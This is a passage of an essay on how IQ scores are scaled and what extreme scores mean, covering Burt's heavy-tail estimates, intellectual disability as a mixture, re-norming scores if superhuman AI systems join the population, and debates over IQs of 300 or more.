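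Extended norms give credit for correct answers that don't raise a child's score under ordinary norms. On a subtest with 70 raw points, for example, 60 might be enough for the top scaled score of 19. A child with 61 points and a child with 69 would then both get 19 under ordinary norms. Extended norms give the second child a higher score by extrapolating the relation between raw points and scaled scores beyond the range where the norm sample has enough people. Publishers can check the result against a separate group of highly gifted children. This can show that 69 points are harder to get than 61, but not how many children in the general population would get 69, because the group was chosen for being gifted. How much higher the second child scores therefore depends on an assumption about the tail of the distribution.

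BKD (2009), a member of an online forum on gifted children, posted an excerpt from Pearson's report on an earlier version of these norms. According to the excerpt, the norms were meant to separate children scoring above 150 from those scoring between 130 and 150. The normal curve predicts only one child above 150 in a norm sample of 2,200.

The Stanford–Binet has an extended IQ score for the same purpose. Some psychologists kept using a decades-old edition of that test with gifted children, partly because it could give higher scores. Reported scores are also hard to compare because tests use different SDs. According to the website abelard, the Cattell test used by Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, had an SD of 24. A score of 148 on that test is equivalent to 130 on a Wechsler test.

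### Counting very bright children

In the early 1960s, Britain's Minister of Education told Parliament that little more than one or two children in a million had an IQ of 175 or higher. The estimate came from the normal curve, and many headmasters thought it far too low. The psychologist Cyril Burt examined the question in *Is Intelligence Distributed Normally?* (1963), which abelard reproduces.

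Burt had Stanford–Binet results for 4,665 English children. He removed 142 of them because their low scores might have come from illness, injury or a poor environment, and rescaled the rest to an SD of 15. A normal curve fitted the remaining 4,523 scores badly, because there were too many children in the centre and at both extremes. Burt calculated that the odds were well over a million to one against such a poor fit arising by chance. Pearson's Type IV curve fitted well. Burt had expected this because he believed that a few genes with large effects act alongside many with small ones.

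Burt estimated from the fitted curve that IQs above 160 were more than ten times as common as the normal curve predicts, and that nearly 77 children per million had an IQ of 175 or higher. He put the normal curve's prediction for 175 or higher at 3 or 4 per million, but the correct figure, at +5 SD, is 0.3, so the two curves disagree even more than he thought. His estimate of nearly 77 per million is of the same order of magnitude as the logistic curve's 115.

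These estimates go well beyond the data, as Burt himself said of the figure for 175. At 77 per million, a sample of 4,523 would most likely include nobody with an IQ of 175. Even at twelve times the normal rate, it would include only one or two children above 160. The sample shows that the children's scores did not follow a normal curve overall, but the figure for 175 depends on the Type IV curve continuing to hold where there were no children to check it against.

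Burt's results also call for caution because, after his death in 1971, critics accused him of falsifying IQ data to support his theories of heredity. Psi Encyclopedia's *Cyril L Burt* describes the evidence as circumstantial, and the charge remains disputed. A partial check comes from almost 3,000 American children who took the revised Stanford–Binet test in the 1930s. Their scores also had heavier tails than a normal curve, but much less so than Burt's. Excess kurtosis, a measure of heavy tails that is 0 for the normal curve and 1.2 for the logistic, was 0.92 in Burt's sample and between 0.30 and 0.35 in the American one.

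In the 1920s Lewis Terman searched Californian schools for pupils with IQs of 140 or more. Of those he selected, 6.7 percent scored at least 170, which Burt converted to between 300 and 600 per million of all pupils. The normal curve predicts 1.5 per million. Part of the gap arises because Californian city children averaged 4 or 5 points above the country as a whole and the test's SD was nearer 16 than 15. These differences are small, but using an average of 104.5 and an SD of 16 raises the prediction 14-fold, to about 21 per million. The rate Burt calculated from Terman's results is still at least 14 times higher than that.

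In a search of New York that was not exhaustive, the psychologist Leta Hollingworth found at least a dozen children with scores above 180, or about 20 per million. The normal curve predicts one in 20 million. But Burt's own surveys show that counts of the rarest children depend heavily on which schools the researcher visits. Among roughly 1,600 Oxford children, he found six with scores equivalent to 175 or more, nearly all from one school for the children of university teachers. He found none among almost eight times as many children in Liverpool's state elementary schools.

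Burt also tried to estimate the number from achievements. He counted about 75 eminent men among 2.5 million people born in the British Isles between 1801 and 1830 who lived to at least 45, which is 30 per million, and doubled the figure to allow for talented people without opportunities. The result, 60 per million, seems to support his curve well, but the doubling is a guess, and he first suggested an IQ of about 200 for these men, then lowered the cutoff to 175 to answer an objection.

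*Are There More Gifted People Than Would Be Expected in a Normal Distribution?* (Warne, Godwin and Smith, 2013) uses the term "overabundance hypothesis" for the belief that gifted people are more common than the normal curve predicts. The early counts support this hypothesis for the scores used at the time, but these were mostly ratio IQs, which don't fix how many children reach a given score. Ranking the same children and converting their ranks to scores with a normal curve would have removed the excess without changing anyone's ability.

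### The distribution of achievements

Achievements such as papers, prizes and goals have an advantage over test scores because people can count them. In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) compared how well a normal curve and a power law fit 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. In a power law, the number of people falls by the same factor every time output doubles, which gives it a far heavier tail than a normal curve.

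The power law fitted better than a normal curve in all 54 academic fields, all 42 samples of entertainers and 31 of 42 samples of politicians. In agriculture, 25,006 authors published articles in the top five journals over nine and a half years. A normal curve with the same average and standard deviation predicts that about 35 of them would have ten or more articles, but 460 did. Among 3,313 Grammy nominees, 64 had more than ten nominations, compared with a prediction of 5.

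A normal curve could not have fit these data well. Authors in agriculture averaged 1.91 articles with a standard deviation of 2.54, so a normal curve would give more than a fifth of them fewer than zero articles. The sampling makes the fit worse, because it included only authors with at least one article in a top journal and left out the many researchers with none.

Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2013) make this objection more generally in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, arguing that a measure can show how job performance is distributed only if it meets seven conditions. It must reflect behaviour, combine several behaviours, and cover the full range of performers and of performance. It must also cover a limited time, compare similar jobs and not be distorted by people's motives. In data from workplaces, laboratories, sport and computer simulations, measures that broke one or more of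 these conditions tended to look highly skewed, and the normal curve fitted better the closer a measure came to meeting them.

The key demonstration, according to Marritt in *The performance distribution in your organisation is not the one you think*, shows what happens when researchers sample only the upper tail of a normal curve. It is easy to reproduce. Of the people above +2 SD, about 94 percent are below +3, almost 6 percent are between +3 and +4, and about one in 700 is above +4. On a graph, this group looks like many ordinary performers and a few stars, even though it came from a normally distributed population.

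Aguinis later revised the power-law claim as well. In *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (2017), Joo, Aguinis and Bradley compared seven distributions on 229 samples totaling about 625,000 people. An exponential tail, in which the number of people eventually falls by a constant factor for each equal addition to output, best described 75 percent of the samples. This tail is heavier than a normal one and lighter than a power law. They attribute it to some people steadily increasing their output faster than others. Most of these samples are therefore still skewed, but less extremely than the power-law claim implied.

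None of this shows how ability is distributed, because small differences in ability can produce large differences in output. If finishing a paper takes eight steps, one researcher is 30 percent more productive than another at each, and these advantages multiply, the first researcher is about eight times as productive overall. Early success can also bring better jobs and more collaborators, which lead to more papers.

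Scores, achievements and ability therefore need separate answers. IQ scores are roughly normal because test publishers make them so. Achievements are often heavily skewed, and how skewed depends on what researchers count and whom they include. The distribution of ability has no definite shape until someone justifies a scale for it, since an order-preserving transformation can turn any smooth distribution into any other. Burt noticed psychologists reasoning in a circle about this. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike had argued that intelligence is exactly normal if measured in truly equal units, and when a distribution wasn't normal, his followers concluded that the units weren't equal.

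### Six-sigma people

The same confusion came up in a 2014 online discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which suggests that repeated genetic selection might produce people who are on average smarter than any human who has yet existed. One reader reasoned that because more than a billion people have lived, there has probably been someone 6 SDs above the average, with an IQ of 190. The reader concluded that the average would have to rise by 90 points.

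Another participant objected that the normal distribution is only a model and that nothing guarantees it works that far out. Someone then asked whether IQ isn't normal by construction. IQ scores are, but that doesn't guarantee that the underlying ability follows a normal curve at the extremes.

If IQ means a person's rank among everyone who has ever lived, converted to a score with the normal curve, then one person in a billion has an IQ above 190 by definition. One participant pointed out that about 108 billion people have been born. Under this definition, about 107 of them had IQs above 190 and the highest was around 201, regardless of what we discover about people.

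If IQ means a score on an actual test, the publisher set the scale using a few thousand people, and how many people would reach 190 is an empirical question. The normal curve is then a model that could be badly wrong. If scores followed a logistic curve instead, the highest scorer among 108 billion people would be expected to score about 310.

The choice matters for Bostrom's suggestion. Geneticists estimate the effect of selection from differences among ordinary people, so their forecast of the gain is on a scale fixed near the middle of the range. Whether a gain of 90 or 100 points would take the average past the best human in history depends on that person's score on the same scale. We can't tell from the person's rank, first out of 108 billion, whether that score could be near 200, near 300 or somewhere else.

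## What happens to the scale when superintelligent systems join the population?

Statisticians call a population a mixture if it contains two or more groups with different distributions. If AI systems joined the human population and every one of them outscored every person, the combined population would be an extreme mixture. A milder mixture already exists among people, at the low end of the IQ scale.

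### Severe intellectual disability

Severe intellectual disability is more common than the normal curve predicts. The Association for Retarded Citizens' *The Prevalence of Mental Retardation* (1982) puts the predicted rate of IQs below 50 at about one in a thousand. It also cites a review of 27 studies of children with IQs that low, almost all of which found between three and five per thousand. The reviewers settled on four, which is four times the prediction. The prediction of one in a thousand fits a standard deviation of about 16 points. With a standard deviation of 15, the normal curve predicts only one in 2,300, so the reviewers' figure is about nine times the prediction.

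The mismatch gets worse at lower scores. *The origins of intellectual disability* (Plomin, 2022) discusses a study of more than four million Swedes, of whom 0.9 percent had a diagnosis of intellectual disability. A tenth of these cases were severe or profound, or about 900 per million people. Severe disability corresponds roughly to an IQ of 35 or lower, and under the normal curve only 7 people per million would score that low. The comparison is loose because doctors don't diagnose disability from IQ alone, but the curve underestimates the number of cases by a factor of more than 100.

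In 1938 Lionel Penrose suggested that most intellectual disability is the low end of ordinary variation, but that severe disability has causes of its own. The psychologist Ed Zigler later made a similar division. According to Hodapp (2021), people in Zigler's "organic" group have a clear physical cause and often have IQs below 50, while people in the "cultural–familial" group have no clear cause and mostly have IQs of 50 to 70. Physical causes include chromosomal disorders, new mutations and possibly a lack of oxygen around birth. One of these can lower a person's ability far more than any of the thousands of common genetic variants, so the argument that many small causes produce a normal curve doesn't apply to them.

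*Discontinuity in the genetic and environmental causes of the intellectual disability spectrum* (Reichenberg, Cederlöf and colleagues, 2015) tested Penrose's idea on the siblings of people with disabilities. Siblings share many genes and usually a home, so if severe disability came from an unusually large dose of the ordinary causes, the siblings of severely disabled people should also have low scores. The data came from compulsory military testing in Sweden and Israel, which graded conscripts from 1 to 9, with an average of about 5.

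In Sweden, men with a brother in the lowest grade, which held the bottom 3 percent, averaged 3.31, against 5.10 for all brothers in the study. The difference is equivalent to about 14 IQ points. But the 400 men with a severely disabled brother averaged 5.17, close to the average for all brothers. In Israel, men with a brother in the lowest grade averaged 3.36, against 5.49 for all brothers, and the 297 men with a severely disabled brother averaged 4.90. Reichenberg and colleagues describe men with a severely disabled brother as indistinguishable from the population. That seems slightly too strong for Israel, where their shortfall is equivalent to nearly 5 IQ points and is hard to attribute to chance. It is still far smaller than the shortfall of about 16 points among the brothers of men in the lowest grade.

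The two groups also overlap in their causes. *Evidence for the additivity of rare and common variant burden* examined 1,096 Finnish patients, about half of them with mild disability. Rare, damaging variants were more frequent in the more severe cases, while common variants associated with lower cognitive function contributed equally to mild and severe cases. The effects of the two kinds of variant added up, so a severely disabled person may be affected by both.

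### How a small group changes the tail

Suppose 996 people in every 1,000 come from a normal distribution with an average of 100 and an SD of 15, and the other four come from a separate group with an average of 35 and an SD of 12. These figures are invented, but they reproduce the observed rate of scores below 50.

Out of every thousand people in the whole population, 0.43 from the main group and 3.6 from the small group score below 50, for a total of about 4. The small group therefore makes up nine tenths of the people below 50, but only 15 percent of the people below 70. It lowers the average of the whole population by a quarter of a point and raises the SD from 15 to 15.5. It would be hard to detect from the middle of the distribution alone.

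This mixture is bimodal, meaning its distribution has two peaks, but the second peak, near 35, is only about one two-hundredth as high as the main one and would look like a flat line on an ordinary graph. Even two normal groups of equal size and spread produce two peaks only if their averages are more than 2 SDs apart. A single peak is therefore weak evidence that a population contains only one group. Reichenberg and colleagues could separate the two groups because they had medical records and family relationships as well as test scores.

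### Scoring everyone by rank

Suppose AI systems take the same tests as people, and the weakest AI outscores the strongest person. The IQ each person and AI system gets depends on the scoring rule.

The simplest rule is to rank people and AIs in one list and re-norm the scale from those ranks. With one AI and 8.2 billion people, the Rankit method gives the AI an IQ of 197 and the best human 194. The best human had scored 197 before the AI was added. These scores don't depend on how far ahead the AI really is.

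Adding more AIs lowers the best human's score and also shrinks the gap between that person and the weakest AI:

| Number of AIs added | IQ of the best human | IQ of the median human | Lead of the weakest AI over the best human, in IQ points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 | 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 177 | 100 | 0.003 |
| 1 million | 155 | 100 | 0.000004 |
| 8.2 billion | 100 | 90 | 0.000000002 |

No one's ability changes from row to row. The lead shrinks because the best human and the weakest AI are always next to each other in the ranking, and the gap between neighbours' scores depends on where they fall on the normal curve. As the number of AIs rises from one to the number of people, the pair moves from the very end of the curve, where scores are far apart, to the middle, where they are closest together.

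In that last case, people fill the bottom half of the list and AIs fill the top half, with the boundary at an IQ of 100. The median human is at the 25th percentile of the combined population and scores 90, while the median AI is at the 75th and scores 110. Differences between high scorers' IQs almost disappear. Someone who used to score 130 now scores 99.6, and someone who used to score 145 now scores 99.97. People who used to score 70 and 85 now score 66 and 79, so most of the difference between their scores remains.

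The combined scores form a single bell curve, however far apart the two groups are. Ranking removes the gap between them because nobody falls inside it. A reader given only an unlabeled list of IQs could not tell that the population contained two groups.

### Scoring by average and SD

The other way to re-norm is to subtract the whole population's average from each raw score and divide by the SD. This keeps the shape of the distribution, so two separate peaks remain separate. But it requires raw scores whose differences are meaningful, which a ranking can't supply. A group that scores far above the rest also increases the SD, which makes its own lead smaller on the new scale.

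Suppose there are equal numbers of people and AIs, each group has an SD of 1 on some agreed scale, and their averages are D apart. The overall average is halfway between them, so each group's average is D/2 away from it. The overall variance, which is the square of the SD, is the variance within the groups plus the square of that distance, or 1 + D²/4. The average human's IQ is therefore

100 − 15 × (D/2) / √(1 + D²/4),

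and the average AI's IQ is the same distance above 100. If the groups are 2 SDs apart, the averages are 89.4 and 110.6. If they are 10 SDs apart, the averages are 85.3 and 114.7. At 100 SDs they are within a hundredth of a point of 85 and 115, and they never go past those values. A tenfold increase in the real gap, from 10 SDs to 100, adds about a third of a point to the average AI's IQ.

A single outlier among N cases can also lie no more than √(N − 1) SDs from the average, whatever is being measured. *How Deviant Can You Be?* (Samuelson, 1968) opens by remarking that nobody can be a million SDs above the average, because fewer than 4 billion people were alive at the time.

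The proof starts by finding the most extreme arrangement. If any two of the other cases differ, moving both to the point halfway between them keeps the overall average the same but lowers the SD, so the outlier is more SDs from the average. Repeating this eventually puts all the other cases at one point. We can call that point 0 and put the outlier at 1. The average is then 1/N and the SD is √(N − 1)/N. The outlier is (N − 1)/N above the average, and dividing this by the SD gives √(N − 1).

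*Laguerre Samuelson Inequality* (2019) finds the same arrangement by computer. Among the sets of four numbers tested, the most extreme has three nearly equal values and a fourth that is 1.732 (√3) SDs from the average. The limit applies when the SD is calculated from the whole population, including the outlier.

If one AI joins a group of 100 people, N is 101, so the AI can be at most 10 SDs above the average and its IQ can't exceed 250. This limit depends only on the number of people in the group. With 2,020 people, the size of the sample used to norm the current Wechsler test, it is 774. With 8.2 billion people it is about 1.36 million, which is unlikely to be a constraint in practice.

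The next table shows how the AI's score approaches 250 in the group of 100 people. For comparison, the last column gives its score against fixed human norms, extended in a straight line.

| AI's lead over the average human, in human SDs | IQ after re-norming with the AI included | IQ on fixed human norms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 206 | 250 |
| 100 | 249.2 | 1,600 |
| 1,000 | 249.99 | 15,100 |

Someone with access to all 101 scores could still calculate the AI's lead in human SDs. When the AI is 1,000 human SDs ahead, the average human scores 98.5, and the SD among the humans shrinks from 15 IQ points to 0.15. The AI is about 151 points above the average human, and 151 divided by 0.15 is roughly 1,000. Re-norming by average and SD therefore keeps the information about the gap that ranking destroys, but almost none of it remains in the AI's own score. The calculated lead is also only as meaningful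 as the spacing of the raw scores.

### Scoring AIs on fixed human norms

Fixed norms avoid both of these limits. AI scores don't count toward the average or the SD, so however many AIs there are, the median human still scores 100, a person who scored 130 still scores 130, and an AI's score has no upper limit in principle. This makes fixed norms the better choice for tracking improvements in AI over time.

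A test's norm table has no entry above the highest raw score, so the ceiling that limits very bright children's scores also limits AIs' scores. If a test had 60 questions, and people averaged 35 correct answers with an SD of 7, a straight-line conversion would give full marks an IQ of 154. An AI that answered every question correctly would score 154 however able it was, because the test had no more questions.

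Tasks without a maximum score don't have this problem, but the IQ they give a computer depends heavily on how raw scores are converted. If people average 10 sums a minute on a mental arithmetic test, with an SD of 3, and a computer does 10 billion a minute, a straight-line conversion gives the computer an IQ of about 50 billion. The psychologist could instead use ratios of speed, counting each 1.3-fold increase as one SD. This changes little among ordinary people, since 13 sums a minute still earns a score of 115. But the computer's IQ falls to about 1,285, because it is a billion times faster than the average person, which is about 79 such steps.

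Data from people can't settle which conversion is right so far beyond human speeds. A psychologist might find that one conversion predicts people's school results slightly better, but this would only support using it for speeds that people reach, and extending it to 10 billion sums a minute would be a further assumption. Fixed norms put no limit on the AI's score, but the size of the unit has to be justified by a reason from outside the human data. Scoring by rank avoids this problem because it discards the size of the gap.

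### How should copies of one model be counted?

Anyone who re-norms the scale has to decide who belongs to the population. A census can count people, but AI systems are harder to count because a company can run one trained model as thousands of separate copies, start more when demand rises and shut them down a minute later.

Scores depend heavily on whether we count each copy of a model as a separate member of the population. If a company trains one model that outscores every human and runs a million copies, re-norming by rank gives the best human an IQ of 194 if we count the model once and 155 if we count every copy. Running more copies also lowers the highest score each copy can have. Samuelson extends the inequality to several outliers at once, which may be on either side of the average. If all of them are above it, the same algebra limits each copy to √(n/r) SDs above the average, where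 n is the number of people and r the number of copies. With 100 people, one copy can have an IQ of up to 250, four copies up to 175 each, and 25 copies up to 130 each.

Test publishers count identical twins as two people, even though their scores are much alike. In the Swedish data of Reichenberg and colleagues, the correlation was 0.83. Counting identical copies of a model only once would depart from this practice, though it may seem obvious because a second copy adds no information about the range of abilities. Copies of one model can also give different answers to the same question, because many systems choose their words partly at random. But unless the copies have different instructions or memories, those differences are more like one person's results on two different days than like the differences between twins.

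The right way to count copies of an AI system probably depends on what the score is for. A job applicant competing with AI systems cares how many copies are available for work, because a thousand copies can fill a thousand jobs. A researcher who wants to know how varied minds are should count all copies of a model as one, but would still have to decide whether two versions with slightly different training are one mind or two. Counting by hours worked or by computing power would give different scores. These choices have nothing to do with how able the model is, which seems a good reason to measure its ability on fixed human norms, where the score doesn't depend on them.

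### Why human samples could not have shown the second peak

If AI systems formed a second peak far above the human one, a century of intelligence testing would have given no sign of it, because everyone tested was human. A larger sample makes a rare group easier to find because each extra person might belong to it. No person can belong to a group of AI systems, so testing all 8.2 billion people would reveal no more about that group than testing 2,000.

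Choosing whom to test can also remove a group from the data. The score distributions in Reichenberg and colleagues leave out people with severe disabilities because they didn't take the conscription tests. Hospital records show that this group existed. But the scores in the Swedish comparison, which includes more than 380,000 pairs of brothers, don't show a second group at the bottom. The testers had also scaled the scores to follow a normal curve, which would have hidden a small bump even if the group had been tested.

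In the paper that abelard reproduces, Cyril Burt found that the normal curve fitted his full sample of English children badly. He noted that it would have seemed very plausible in a smaller sample with nobody above 150 or below 60, like those in many published surveys. He also expected rare genes with large effects to be harmful more often than helpful, which would make the lower tail longer than the upper one. This may be part of why the clearest example of a separate group among people is at the bottom of the scale. The genetic argument is about what mutations do to human brains, so it doesn't apply to machines that engineers design and train to do well.

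The normal curve's figure of one person in a billion above 190 therefore applies at most to people. We can't infer from it that a mind above 190 is improbable in general, just as we can't infer from people's heights how tall a crane can be. We also can't use it to predict where AI systems would form a second peak, because the human scores collected before those systems existed would be the same whether their average was 5 human SDs above ours or 500.

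## What would an IQ of 300 mean?

Human test scores can't show where a superhuman mind would fall on the IQ scale, but people still discuss IQs of 300, 1,000 and even 6,455. An IQ of 300 could mean that a person is extremely rare, that a young child performs like an adult, or that someone has a very large amount of an underlying ability. Most people who imagine such a person seem to mean the last of these, but IQ tests have no unit for measuring an amount of ability.

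### Rarity

With 15 points per SD, a score of 300 is 13.3 SDs above the average. On a normal curve, about one person in 10⁴⁰ scores that high. About 108 billion people have ever lived, so human history would have to repeat about 10²⁹ times to produce one such person. The top scorer among the 8.2 billion people alive today has an IQ of about 195 by this measure, or 197 under the Rankit method.

These odds depend on the choice of test and curve. On the Cattell test, which had an SD of 24, one person in 25 quadrillion (2.5 × 10¹⁶) would reach 300. On a Wechsler test whose scores followed the logistic curve, one person in 32 billion would, or about three people in history.

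We can't infer what people can do from how rare they are. In a mailing list post, *What would an IQ of 500 or 1000 look like?*, Lubkin (2015) considers the smartest of 10³⁰ naturally born people. Human biology might reach its limit long before that, in which case this person would be no smarter than the smartest of 10¹². The normal curve would still give the two IQs of 272 and 206. Alternatively, Lubkin suggests, genetic combinations that have never occurred might bring abilities we know nothing about. We couldn't tell from the scores which of these was true.

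Lubkin applies the same reasoning to the bottom of the scale. The normal curve puts one person in a billion below an IQ of 10 and one in 137 million below 15. Lubkin thinks human biology sets a lower limit on intelligence, and that giving these two people different scores is pointless. Severe disability is much more common than the normal curve predicts, but the argument about a biological limit doesn't depend on the exact frequencies.

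Rarity also has no clear meaning for a mind that ordinary human reproduction didn't produce. For an AI, or a person whose genome was edited at the embryo stage, "one in 10⁴⁰" at most describes how often ordinary reproduction would produce an equally able person.

### Mental age

The older ratio IQ, which divides mental age by actual age, can reach 300 much more easily. A six-year-old who performs like an average eighteen-year-old has a ratio IQ of 18/6 × 100 = 300. Such a child would be astonishing, but would do no better on the test than an average eighteen-year-old.

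The ratio formula doesn't work for adults, so only a child can have a ratio IQ of 300. If a six-year-old with that score never improved, it would fall to 200 at age nine, 150 at twelve and 100 at eighteen, so we can't tell from the score how able the child will become.

### Amount of ability

Someone might instead mean that the difference in intelligence between people with IQs of 200 and 300 is as large as the difference between people with IQs of 100, the average, and 200. This requires an interval scale that continues beyond the human range.

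Height can be measured in units that don't depend on how rare a given height is. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, was 272 cm tall because of an overactive pituitary gland. If American men average 175 cm with an SD of 7 cm, he was nearly 14 SDs above the average. The normal curve puts fewer than one man in 10⁴³ at that height, so it is useless as a guide to how often such men are born. But a tape measure could still show that he was 97 cm taller than average.

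We can define an IQ of 300 as 13.3 SDs above the mean in ability, but an SD of ability has a definite size only if we can measure ability in some other way, and nobody has an equivalent of the tape measure for intelligence.

### An argument about enhanced humans

A discussion on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, covered most of these problems in a few comments. It began with a post about how parents might one day have children with extreme genetic scores for traits such as intelligence. In a footnote to *Superbabies*, Constantin (2024) warns that a genetic score higher than anyone's in the original data may no longer predict the trait. For example, a healthy ten-foot-tall human is probably impossible, however high the genetic score for height. Constantin adds that it isn't clear what it would mean to be a 300-IQ human.

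One commenter replied that IQ is ordinal, so a score of 300 only means being smarter than all but about one in 10⁴⁰ naturally born people. The commenter also thought skull size, the brain's energy supply and the speed of signals between neurons probably limit human intelligence. People with IQs of 250, 300, 1,000 and 10,000 would then all be at that limit, and so about equally smart.

IQ is indeed ordinal, but the limit is a separate claim about biology. Even if naturally born people have such a limit, people with edited genomes might have a different one, since editing could change the size or chemistry of the brain.

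Someone argued that larger brains should keep bringing benefits well beyond the human range, but noted that brain volume explains only about 10 percent of the variance in intelligence. Size alone is therefore an unpromising route to an IQ of 300. Explaining 10 percent of the variance corresponds to a correlation of 0.32, so each extra SD of brain volume goes with about 5 IQ points, and reaching 300 would take a brain 42 SDs larger than average. This estimate assumes that larger brains cause higher scores and that the relation holds for brains larger than any human has.

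The first commenter then explained that they were objecting to the scale. Engineering a smarter human might be possible, they said, but anyone smarter than every human would have an infinite IQ, and we would need a new scale. The infinity comes from the scoring formula and doesn't measure anything. Two enhanced people would both have infinite IQs even if one could solve every problem the other could and many more, so their scores couldn't rank them. A new scale could rank enhanced people against each other, but it would need something more to show how far apart their abilities are.

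The reply was that breeders can grow maize with more protein than any earlier maize, and standard deviations are still a useful way to describe such maize. The first commenter answered that we can weigh protein in grams, whereas IQ is like the Mohs hardness scale, where a new material that scratches everything else just goes at the top.

This is a good answer to the maize example, but the history of hardness also partly supports the other side. Friedrich Mohs introduced his scale in 1812. Engineers later measured hardness by pressing a small diamond point into a material and dividing the force by the area of the dent. On one such test, the Knoop test, corundum (9 on the Mohs scale) scores about 2,000 and diamond (10) scores 7,000 or more. The step from 9 to 10 is therefore more than twice as large as all the steps from 1 to 9 combined. An ordinal scale can thus gain distances between its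 ranks if someone finds a suitable physical measurement. These tests also become less reliable near the top, because a diamond point can deform when pressed into something as hard as diamond.

The last commenter in this part of the discussion replied that some mental tests already have absolute units. Reaction time is measured in milliseconds, digit span is the number of digits a person can repeat from memory, and vocabulary is a count of words. We could then ask what reaction time to expect from someone a given number of SDs above average on g, the general factor psychologists calculate from the correlations among mental tests. The commenter considered this as concrete as grams of protein.

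Suppose the average reaction time is 300 milliseconds, with an SD of 60, and speed correlates 0.5 with g. Someone 13.3 SDs above average on g should then be 6.7 SDs faster than average. On a linear scale, that gives a reaction time of −100 milliseconds, so the person would respond before the signal. The commenter suggested a roughly lognormal distribution, which avoids this. If each SD makes people 1.2 times as fast, the predicted time is 89 milliseconds, or 145 if the correlation is 0.3. We could check these predictions with a clock, which is an advantage over a bare IQ of 300. But milliseconds measure speed, and a simple electronic switch reacts in less than one without being intelligent, so we would still need to know how much intelligence a given gain in speed represents.

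Digit span has the same weakness. Around 1980 the psychologists Anders Ericsson and William Chase trained a student, Steve Faloon, whose initial span of 7 digits was about average. After about 230 hours of practice he could repeat 79, largely by treating groups of digits as running times. His span for letters stayed at about 6, so the count of 79, though accurate, measured a skill with digits and not a huge increase in memory, let alone intelligence. The last reply therefore shows that parts of an IQ test have units, but g itself still has none.

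The participants also discussed making tests harder, for instance with shorter time limits, fewer hints or puzzles that combine more rules. Some compared IQ with the Elo ratings of chess players. One participant liked the ideas for harder tests but thought that IQ would still need a new definition beyond the human range. That definition would involve so many free choices that the same performance could be an IQ of 250 under one person's version and 600 under another's.

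### IQs of 1,000 and 6,455

In Nautilus' *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming*, the physicist Stephen Hsu estimates that about 10,000 common genetic variants each have a small effect on intelligence. He expects that a person with the favourable version of every variant would have an ability about 100 SDs above the average, or more than 1,000 IQ points.

Coin tosses show where the 100 comes from. With 10,000 fair coins, the average is 5,000 heads and the SD is 50, so getting all heads is 5,000/50 = 100 SDs above the average. At 15 points per SD, that is an IQ of 1,600. In this model, the maximum with N coins is √N SDs above the average, so spreading the same variation over more variants raises the theoretical maximum.

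The calculation assumes that each variant adds the same amount regardless of the person's other variants. In the coin model, 99.7 percent of people have between 4,850 and 5,150 heads. The assumption could work well for them but fail long before 10,000 heads, for example because two variants that each help on their own have the same effect, so having both adds little. *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (2016), a reply to Hsu, rejects the idea that combining variants would cause a great leap in a quality of the brain that nobody yet understands. That lack of understanding is a reason for doubt, although breeders have often changed traits enormously without understanding them. Hsu notes that breeding has changed some animals and plants by as much as 30 SDs, and that broiler chickens have more than quadrupled in size since 1957.

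More modest proposals raise the same issue. In *All of GeneSmith's Comments + Replies*, GeneSmith, a pseudonymous advocate of using gene editing to improve human intelligence, defends estimates that about 500 edits could raise a person's IQ by 85 points. Jan Christian Refsgaard, a critic in that discussion, points out that this would take an average person to 185, a level that only about 60 of 8 billion people reach under the normal curve. About 95 percent of people score between 70 and 130. Interactions between genes could matter little within that range and hugely outside it, so a model could fit the data well and still make wrong predictions for edited people.

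GeneSmith answers with the example of Shawn Bradley, a former basketball player who is about 7 SDs taller than average. A score that simply added up the effects of his genetic variants was also an extreme outlier. This is some evidence that additive predictions can work far from the average, but Bradley is only one person, and researchers chose him because he was so tall. They could also check the prediction by measuring his height directly. GeneSmith thinks test makers could validate IQ scores up to 150 or 170 at most, so nobody could check a predicted IQ of 1,000 in the same way.

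Hsu himself says it isn't clear whether IQ scores have any meaning in this range. He is confident only that such a person would far exceed the most able of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived. That claim only ranks people by ability, and it could be true even if the gains from extra variants shrank considerably as they accumulated.

Hsu also describes a scale that the Soviet physicist Lev Landau used to rank theorists, in which a score one point lower meant ten times the impact. Landau put Niels Bohr and Paul Dirac at 1 and Einstein at 0.5, so he credited Einstein with about three times their impact. Hsu believes that the scale could extend well below 0.5, and a physicist at −3 would have 10,000 times the impact of one at 1. Landau's scale at least has a stated unit, but nobody measured these impacts, so the numbers are only his opinion of his colleagues.

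In chapter 6 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argues that IQ scores are informative only to the extent that we know how they correlate with practical outcomes. We know, for example, that people with an IQ of 130 are more likely than people with an IQ of 90 to do well in school and in demanding jobs. But if we established that a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do. We wouldn't even know whether it had the general intelligence of an ordinary adult, since it might consist of special-purpose programs for answering test questions.

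The correlations hold quite far up the human range. Hsu cites a long-running study of children who scored in the top 1 percent on a university entrance test before they were 13. Those in the top fifth were 18 times as likely as those in the bottom fifth to earn a doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. But this evidence concerns human children, in whom different mental abilities tend to go together. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that an AI's excellent performance on an IQ test doesn't justify assuming it has broad abilities beyond that kind of task. An AI's score could therefore mean less than the same score from a person, even within the ordinary human range.

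### A century of breeding maize

The maize in the LessWrong discussion has a real counterpart in an experiment that the chemist C. G. Hopkins began at the University of Illinois in 1896. He started with a variety called Burr's White and bred strains for higher or lower oil or protein content. According to *Predicted and Actual Responses During Long-Term Selection for Chemical Composition in Maize* (Leng, 1961), the breeders analysed 120 ears per strain in each generation, later 60, and grew the next generation from the best fifth.

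*From Means to QTL* (Dudley, 2007) reports the results after about a century. After 61 generations, the gap between the high and low strains was 34 times the original standard deviation (SD) for oil and 19 times for protein. These figures imply original SDs of about 4.1 grams of oil and 10.4 grams of protein per kilogram of grain. The table uses these SDs to convert the later results to an IQ-style scale, with an average of 100 and 15 points per SD.

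| Strain | Average at the start, g per kg | Average after about 100 generations, g per kg | Gain in original SDs | Position on an IQ-style scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High oil | 47 | 224 | 43 | about 740 |
| High protein | 109 | 269 | 15 | about 330 |

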